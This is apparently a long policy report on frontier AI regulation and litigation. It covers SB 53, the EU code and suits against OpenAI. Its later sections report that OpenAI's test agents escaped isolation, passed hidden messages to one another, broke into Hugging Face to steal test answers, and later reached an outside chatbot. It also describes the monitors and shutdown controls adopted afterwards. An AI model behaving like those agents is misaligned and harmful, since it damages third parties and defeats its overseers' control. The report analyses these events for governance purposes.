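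On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October Virkkunen spoke publicly about information requests to developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent them to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests followed two incidents that summer in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. Virkkunen listed the same subjects as in August, so these may have been the August requests. In the four months to early December, the publicly reported steps were questions and discussions, with no fine or recall.

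Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes models used for research before they reach the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for one incident, a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, was an internal research model that it never released. However, the Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. If OpenAI had also released a product from the research model's training run, the Commission could argue that the Act covers the research model too. Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether that interpretation is correct.

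### California's choices under SB 53

California officials are working out how to apply a state law that relies heavily on developers' own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, identifies three early choices: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports.

The report is well informed, but its contributors are not detached from the subject. Singer also helped write the 2025 California report that first outlined this approach. One of the other writers now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Few people understand both the technology and the law, so the same people tend to advise governments and work for developers. CSIS found this overlap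 across frontier AI policy, with much the same experts, campaigners and companies contributing to the EU's code and to the state bills.

CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that only three models, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, exceed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU presumes systemic risk but California's law does not apply. The true number above 10^26 is probably higher, because developers seldom disclose how much computation they use. California would find it harder than the EU to cover a small but dangerous model, because its Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, while the European Commission can designate such a model itself. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, subject to the legislature's agreement, but legislators dropped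 that provision.

Deciding how much detail to require is harder. A short framework gives officials little to check a developer's conduct against, but a long one may commit the developer to tests that are obsolete within months or reveal its defences to attackers. Officials could ask for exact wording where a good answer already exists, such as who can stop a release, and for reasons where it doesn't. California could do this by publishing an example, much as METR did with its template.

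Singer and colleagues want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents, but SB 53's definition of these incidents limits what it will get. If someone steals a model's weights, a signatory of the EU's code has five days to report it, while a developer in California has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. Officials also need a way to find the most urgent reports quickly, and they could rank them using the EU's deadlines, which vary by type of harm. They could also invite voluntary reports of near misses, which would fill some of the gap without a new law.

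### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Legislators had amended it until it closely resembled SB 53, with the same revenue and computation thresholds. Illinois's legislature approved SB 315 in 2026. The table uses CSIS's comparison.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
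|---|---|---|---|---|
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside assessment | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Required |
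| Whistleblower protection | Mainly through a separate EU directive | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's deadline for ordinary incidents is much shorter than the other states', but its law is weaker in other ways. Legislators removed whistleblower protection and, after fierce opposition, mandatory outside evaluation. California's legislators had also dropped independent audits from SB 53, while Illinois's kept their requirement for outside audits. Industry pressure can evidently weaken a statute as well as a code of practice, so the risk of such pressure isn't a strong reason to prefer one over the other.

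New York also created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The department's 2017 cybersecurity regulation, which the FTC later drew on for its Safeguards Rule, turned a vague duty into specific requirements, though experts largely agreed on those security measures.

South Korea put more of the detail into binding rules. Its AI Basic Act and a legally binding enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of large advanced systems may have to identify, assess and reduce risks, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The criteria include one numerical threshold, training with more than 10^26 operations, as well as state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, which are not quantified. The decree also gives exact criteria for when a foreign company without a Korean office may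 need a representative in the country, such as averaging at least a million Korean users a day. The science ministry has added guidelines and a help desk, and is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as loss of life.

### How to read a piece of guidance

The legal status of a regulator's guidance determines who can rely on it and who can change it. South Korea's decree binds companies, while the European Commission's guidelines are non-binding and describe how it intends to enforce the law. A company that departs from the guidelines should still expect the Commission to object. The Commission can amend or withdraw them without asking the European Parliament, so it can correct a bad threshold quickly, but a future Commission could loosen a good one just as fast. For anything important, it is worth saving a dated copy and checking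 whether the statute contains the same requirement.

A guidance document may not cover every duty related to its subject. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. It expressly leaves out general-purpose models, so it does not set out a frontier developer's reporting duties for those models.

A regulator or a code's drafters may state what they accept as enough to meet a commitment. Samwald and colleagues use three expressions for this that are easy to confuse. Where they write that a measure "is presumed to be fulfilled" under certain conditions, a signatory that meets the conditions normally needs to do nothing more for that measure. For internal responsibilities, these conditions include a board-level committee to oversee risk and an executive who monitors it without also running research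 or products. A list that begins with "including" is a minimum, according to their glossary, and a company may need to do more. A list of "examples" contains only suggestions. Their safeguards are listed as examples, so a company could comply without using any of the listed filters or access controls, if what it did instead was "appropriate".

Signatories have to record their key decisions and why they chose a particular method, so there should be written reasons for whatever the text leaves to the company's judgement. The AI Office can ask to see this record. The public gets only summaries of frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A customer or investor can still ask for the company's reasons before signing a contract, when the company has more to lose by refusing.

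## Enforcement and lawsuits

A regulator's guidance is only the regulator's opinion of what a vague duty requires. If a company disagrees and somebody sues, a court has to apply the duty to what the company did. In the United States, there are five main ways to use a frontier developer's own words in such a case.

| Legal basis | Who can sue | What they must prove | What a ruling could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
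| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | The developer departed from its framework, failed to publish or report something, or made a materially false statement | What a sentence in the framework requires |
| Consumer protection | The FTC and state attorneys general; in California, also private parties who lost money or property | A practice was unlawful or unfair, or a claim was likely to mislead the public | What people may reasonably understand by a claim that testing is safe |
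| Negligence | An injured person, or the family after a death | The developer took less than reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Which precautions a careful developer takes |
| Charitable or corporate purpose | Attorneys general; sometimes donors, directors or large shareholders | Directors used money or power for something other than the stated purpose | How far directors may trade the mission for profit |
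| Securities | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A statement to investors was materially false or misleading; some claims also require intent or recklessness | Whether a promise was definite enough for investors to rely on |

The exact wording of a company's policy matters most under SB 53, because in a negligence case the policy is only evidence of what a careful developer would do.

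### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that questioned Google about Deep Think, has more than once accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that it had tried to clarify the wording of its Preparedness Framework in the safety report it released with the model, according to Fortune (2026). A company will seldom be in breach of a commitment if it can clarify the wording in the same document that describes its conduct.

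The September allegation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. The framework defines three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For example, a model reaches tier 2 for loss of control if it can do an expert's complex, sustained work and reliably evade detection across a variety of tests.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company did not publish a tier for any of them. OpenAI did publish evaluations under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But Midas points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

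OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was "the foundation" of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas, told Forlini that companies may choose their own rules under SB 53, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

OpenAI's commitment is less clear than this exchange suggests. Forlini describes a commitment to give every new model a tier in four categories. But the framework has no tiers for the fourth category, harmful manipulation, and OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI does not explicitly say that it will publish each model's tier, though it does say that it will "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, record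 the results in a model report and publish details in system cards.

SB 53 fills much of this gap. According to the text in AGORA, a large developer must publish a summary of the assessments it made under its framework, and their results, by the time it releases a new frontier model. If OpenAI reviews the tiers before each release, the tier that a model reached very likely counts as a result that the summary must cover.

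### What the Attorney General would have to decide

Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for the penalty under SB 53, so Midas can do no more than complain. Bonta's office would first have to show that the law covers these models. The estimates that CSIS cites put only one OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's records would show whether a model passed the threshold. If a model fell below it, OpenAI's framework could still apply to that model because of the EU's code, but California could not penalise OpenAI for departing from the framework.

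The June preview may not have counted as a deployment. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. If the preview went mainly to testers, OpenAI did not have to publish anything until July.

The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" gives OpenAI little apparent excuse for omitting a tier for cyberattacks or biological weapons, since it had defined those tiers and was testing for the same abilities. OpenAI has a better excuse for loss of control, where it called most of the tiers "exploratory". But it also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, so it should have some result. Bonta's office would want to know whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately, because the likely breach is a failure to publish if it did and a failure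 to follow the framework if it did not. Employees who assess these risks may report a violation to the Attorney General, and SB 53 forbids the company from retaliating.

OpenAI could argue that its results under the Preparedness Framework are good enough. This is persuasive for cyberattacks, because the older framework describes "Critical" in almost the same words as the newer one uses for tier 3, so anyone can convert Astra's rating to the newer scale. There is no equivalent rating to convert for loss of control.

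The argument also has a drawback for OpenAI. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them. If the Preparedness Framework is the basis of OpenAI's compliance, the state could reply that OpenAI must follow that document too, including its rules on safeguards during development. Midas had already taken this view in February. Legislators also instructed courts to construe SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which makes a narrow reading harder to defend.

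Good faith would not excuse a departure from the framework, because the good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements, such as a mistaken claim of compliance.

The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. One violation for each of the three releases would total at most $3 million, or $9 million if a court counted each model's three missing tiers separately. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion; proportionally, it is like fining someone with $730,000 one dollar. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said its stricter security for training and testing models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a developer could easily find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. A ruling would matter more than the fine, because every developer has used phrases like "where appropriate"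 and none knows how much such a phrase excuses.

### California sues over escaped agents

The state's best-known action since then concerns the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (ABC News, 2026).

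The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state claims that OpenAI instead broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted emails.

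The FTC built its data security complaints in a similar way. A court that accepted this complaint would have to decide what "oversight" of an AI agent means, and whether it includes noticing within hours that hundreds of agents have reached the internet.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for a penalty, while these laws let a court order a company to change what it does. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is at most $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but violations can add up quickly if a court counts one for each person the company misled. The Unfair Competition Law also forbids "unlawful" practices, which lets the state seek an order based on a breach of another statute, such as SB 53. Any order would have to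 specify the measures OpenAI must take, or a court could vacate it as too vague, as happened to the FTC's order in *LabMD*.

A few days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other private groups sought an injunction under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Their case is harder because private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves, and because much of the evidence at the start of their complaint consists of the companies' warnings about AI rather than their promises. The groups quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. If a court treated such warnings as admissions, executives would have good reason to stop giving them.

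Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under consumer law and for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and nuisance. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which may worry an executive more than a fine the company can pay. By October, the FTC was reportedly also investigating OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

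### OpenAI's mission as an enforceable promise

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* explains that a charity's assets in California belong to its charitable purpose, and that the attorney general must make sure they serve that purpose. To restructure its business and raise more money, OpenAI therefore needed the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object.

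This put them in a strong position to ask for safety terms. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board about how its products interact with children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In October they let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, says Bonta won concessions to protect the charitable assets, make safety a priority and keep OpenAI in California. Under Delaware's terms, directors of the for-profit company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

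These conditions are stronger than a framework in one way, because OpenAI can't rewrite them alone. They also show that compliance with a definite term is easier to check than compliance with an open one. The nonprofit had a year to add a director who doesn't also sit on the for-profit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of eleven. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, grades this as meeting the minimum requirements "but not the intent". Critics could count the directors, but nobody outside the boardroom can tell whether directors ignored profit when they approved a model.

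Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, tried to enforce its original mission in court. Donors usually can't, because the attorney general represents the public, so Musk had to argue that OpenAI had made him promises he could enforce. His suit was a poor way to define the mission, because a court can decide what OpenAI owed one donor without saying how a developer must act to benefit humanity. Musk also owned a competitor, and OpenAI (2025) countersued, accusing him of making a "fake takeover bid" to disrupt its future. The case was still useful to others, because litigation forces companies to hand over internal documents. The Economic Security Project cited new evidence from a high-profile lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit status when its coalition urged Bonta to revisit the 2025 agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

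OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. In Delaware, shareholders can sue over that balance if they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Few people could meet this condition while the companies were private, but many pension funds could after a listing.

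### Reasonable care and the tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains had missed the forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of the tugs, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug companies did not supply radios. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

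Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle what care requires. This matters for frontier AI because developers often define "appropriate" by reference to one another. Hand also noted that some tug operators did carry radios, and concluded that they were right and the others "too slack". A plaintiff could make a similar argument from the peer ceiling in the SaferAI study. If G42 can promise an annual external audit, a larger company would have to explain why it can't. But radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and a court would be slower to require a safeguard that nobody had shown to work.

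Under the test as Hand later put it, a person is careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose monitoring costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one in a thousand. It prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so a careful developer would buy it. If it lowers the chance by only one in ten thousand, it prevents $1 million and the developer may reasonably refuse, but nobody knows which figure is right for rare catastrophes.

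Courts are more likely to begin with harms to individual users. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they argue that ChatGPT was defective and OpenAI negligent, which OpenAI denies. They later amended their complaint to rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, which they say the company loosened on self-harm in the year before he died. A company's written policy can help a plaintiff in this way even if it promised nothing, because an older, stricter version shows that the company knew of a precaution and could take it.

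Bonta made a similar point outside court. Insurance Journal reported that he accepted perfection was impossible but called Adam's death avoidable. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, with claims including wrongful death. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, too early and despite internal warnings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If they can prove that, a jury would have to decide how much testing is enough before a launch. SB 53 would not protect a developer here, since its duties add to those under other laws.

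A ruling on chatbots and self-harm would give little guidance on how to secure a model that can help make weapons. Damages also deter less as the possible harm grows. A company that can pay at most $100 billion would bear only a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster, and the victims would bear most of the rest.

### Safety promises in a share prospectus

Anthropic itself warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint quotes this warning from Anthropic's amended registration statement of 10 November 2026, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The filing also includes Anthropic's decision that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

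Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy a company's shares can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement or a misleading omission about safety, or about anything else a reasonable investor would consider important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $50 and the price falls to $40 when a false safety claim comes to light. The buyers lose $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall. SB 53 itself excludes this kind of loss, because it does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property.

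In investor lawsuits, courts usually dismiss claims based on general assurances, such as a commitment to "responsible" development, because no sensible investor relies on them. A statement of present fact, such as "we test every model before release", is much riskier for the company. The risk of a promise about the future falls between the two. Such a promise is misleading if the company did not intend to keep it or left out facts that made keeping it unlikely. A company can also mislead investors by warning that its models "may" escape their test environment when they already have.

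Anthropic's lawyers had reason to include few promises and many warnings in its prospectus, so a prospectus is a good place to look for a company's doubts about its own safeguards. Once the shares trade, investors can also sue over misleading statements elsewhere, including in a safety framework, if they can show intent or recklessness.

Securities law protects investors, however, and their interests may differ from the public's. If a company quietly drops an expensive safeguard and its profits rise, shareholders have no losses to recover. They have a case only once the omission costs them money, which will often be after an accident.

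### Do companies respond by promising less?

SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less, and Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that seems to have responded to that incentive. Anthropic had supported SB 53, but just before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the central promise, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to restore that promise and to replace qualitative thresholds with numbers.

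OpenAI designed its legal framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. xAI removed its two numerical limits within six months of SB 53 taking effect.

However, the law can't explain all of the weakening. Anthropic weakened the policy that it had kept out of its legal filing, even though SB 53 gave it the least reason to change that one. Its staff blamed competition and the pressure that thresholds put on testers. Stelling and colleagues had also found commitments weakening without clear justification before the law took effect. Legal duties have also added content to companies' commitments. OpenAI's legal framework covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which its voluntary framework leaves out, and Midas had something to check because of the legal framework.

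The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that the law leads companies to keep their most definite promises out of the document the state can most easily enforce. Doing so protects them less than it seems to, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that claimed in a voluntary policy to have safeguards it lacked could break the law without violating its official framework.

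### Proposed remedies

Gallagher identifies three gaps: weak minimum requirements for what a framework must contain, no independent check that a company followed it, and nothing to stop the company from weakening it. She thinks auditors alone would not help much, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a framework designed to be easy to meet. She points instead to accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules that companies must follow and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the nonprofit. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. California's law on verifiers partly adopts this approach, but it doesn't require developers to use a verifier.

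The policy writer Dean Ball thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe content, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best practice. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of a statute, but a weaker reason not to require that a framework state who can stop a release, or that a developer publish each model's result against every threshold it has defined. The publication requirement would have settled most of the dispute over the missing tiers.

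A general duty of care, like the British fairness principle that a court upheld in 2011, would make vague drafting less useful. California's legislators came close to such a duty when they wrote in SB 53's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but findings are not binding. Moving those words into the operative part of the law would give the Attorney General something to enforce when a framework omits an important danger.

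Congress could override the state laws or extend their approach nationwide. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. In June OpenAI proposed a federal law that would codify SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

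The easiest gap to narrow is developers' freedom to weaken their own frameworks. In California, a developer can now change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Legislators could require a notice period before a weaker term takes effect, and could hold each model to the framework in force when its training began. A company could still weaken its commitments for future models, but it could no longer respond to a bad test result by weakening the commitments that apply to a model it was about to release.

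## Rewriting commitments after an incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The lawsuits over OpenAI's conduct may take years, but OpenAI began changing its own commitments within weeks. It has published enough dates for outsiders to follow what changed and how long each change took.

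### Ten weeks from the first sign to disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never planned to release caused most of the damage. OpenAI ran many copies of it as agents on separate tasks and meant to keep them offline and isolated from each other. The agents got around both restrictions, shared what they found and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test.

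| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents where it should not be able to |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
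| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

An OpenAI team saw warning signs about seven weeks before the 19 July alert. But the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant.

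### Two definitions the escape did not meet

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody.

The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The escape arguably qualified, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the agents mostly defeated technical controls, which may not count as deception, and it is debatable whether stealing test answers shows a higher risk of mass death.

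*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. This gap in the law was partly deliberate, since legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill in 2024 instead of vetoing it.

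They did, however, require large developers to regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. A developer could therefore tell California that its agents might escape, but not report it when some of them do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar gap. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, but only a model rated Critical needs them during development. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the breach, as High. Some AI safety experts took the breach as a sign of Critical ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Even if they were right, a company rates a model after testing it, so the safeguards required for a Critical model would start too late to make those tests safe.

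The safeguards had a similar gap. Before July, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many large training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test when run with ChatGPT's usual setup and instructions.

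### What changed, and what is still a proposal

| Text or decision | Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of training and tests | 18 August | 28 | In use, by OpenAI's own choice |
| New Preparedness Framework | 18 August | 28 | Promised, with no date |
| Amendment to SB 53 | 21 August | 31 | Proposed by OpenAI |
| "Critical" rating for Astra | 1 September | 42 | Made under the existing framework |
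| Account of safeguards at each stage | 18 November | 120 | OpenAI's description of its practice |
| State baselines, shutdown power and limits on self-improvement | 18 November | 120 | Recommended to California, not law |

OpenAI didn't need anyone else's agreement to make the changes already in effect, and it doesn't need anyone's agreement to reverse them. The changes that would bind other developers, or prevent OpenAI from reversing its own, are still proposals.

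### The price of monitoring

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI told reporters that the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach. It did have another reason to make them, because it had concluded on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model not involved in the incident.

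The announcement described monitoring that OpenAI already required, but did not include a new framework. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring is required when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

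This is far more specific than a promise of "appropriate" monitoring because it includes a trigger, a time and an action. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so a court applying Learned Hand's test would at least have a figure for the burden of the precaution.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

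However, OpenAI made these commitments in a blog post. It plans to combine them in the Preparedness Framework, not in the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

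### What "Critical" required of Astra

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical. A model reaches this level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra produced working attacks against a well-protected browser and operating system.

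At the "Critical" level, the framework requires only that OpenAI "sufficiently minimize" the risks. The company interpreted this quite strictly for development. It required its tightest isolation for all work on Astra, monitored every use of the model with tools, and paused work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Outsiders could check much less of what the word meant for release. OpenAI announced the rating and its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient in the same post, 25 days after it first said it could not rule the rating out. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it had other filters to catch some of the requests that Astra did not refuse. It also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. But it did not say what refusal rate would have been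 too low for release, so readers can't tell whether Astra passed easily or barely.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, had already identified this weakness. It praised OpenAI for including the risk of misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the safeguards sections did not specify any level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

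OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. The result is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced the behaviour it saw in July, but weaker evidence about behaviour nobody had seen yet.

### A second escape

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a process for staff to report problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four days later, an agent in training got past its isolation by a different route and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*).

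If this alert was of the most serious kind, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit by two hours. Still, OpenAI had needed weeks to understand similar behaviour in the spring. After the alert, it suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocks.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the resulting system, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they do. Before internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily staff can monitor it. Employees then use the model for real work, where it can access the internet, company messages and source code.

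These stages remove much of the doubt about whether a company "deploys" a model that only its own staff use. OpenAI now calls such internal use deployment and attaches specific tests to it. The governance is less definite because the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions at each stage but apparently doesn't have to.

OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, but that doesn't include the time between the misbehaviour and the order. In September, nearly all the delay came before anyone stopped the work, so a faster shutdown alone would hardly have helped. The more useful change is that OpenAI now stops the work automatically when its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet. For other kinds of misbehaviour, a person may still have to decide whether to stop the work.

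The new disclosure policy is broader than SB 53. OpenAI says it will investigate any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and disclose the failure where possible and appropriate. OpenAI decides what is appropriate, which matters to outsiders who want to rely on the policy.

### OpenAI's request to California

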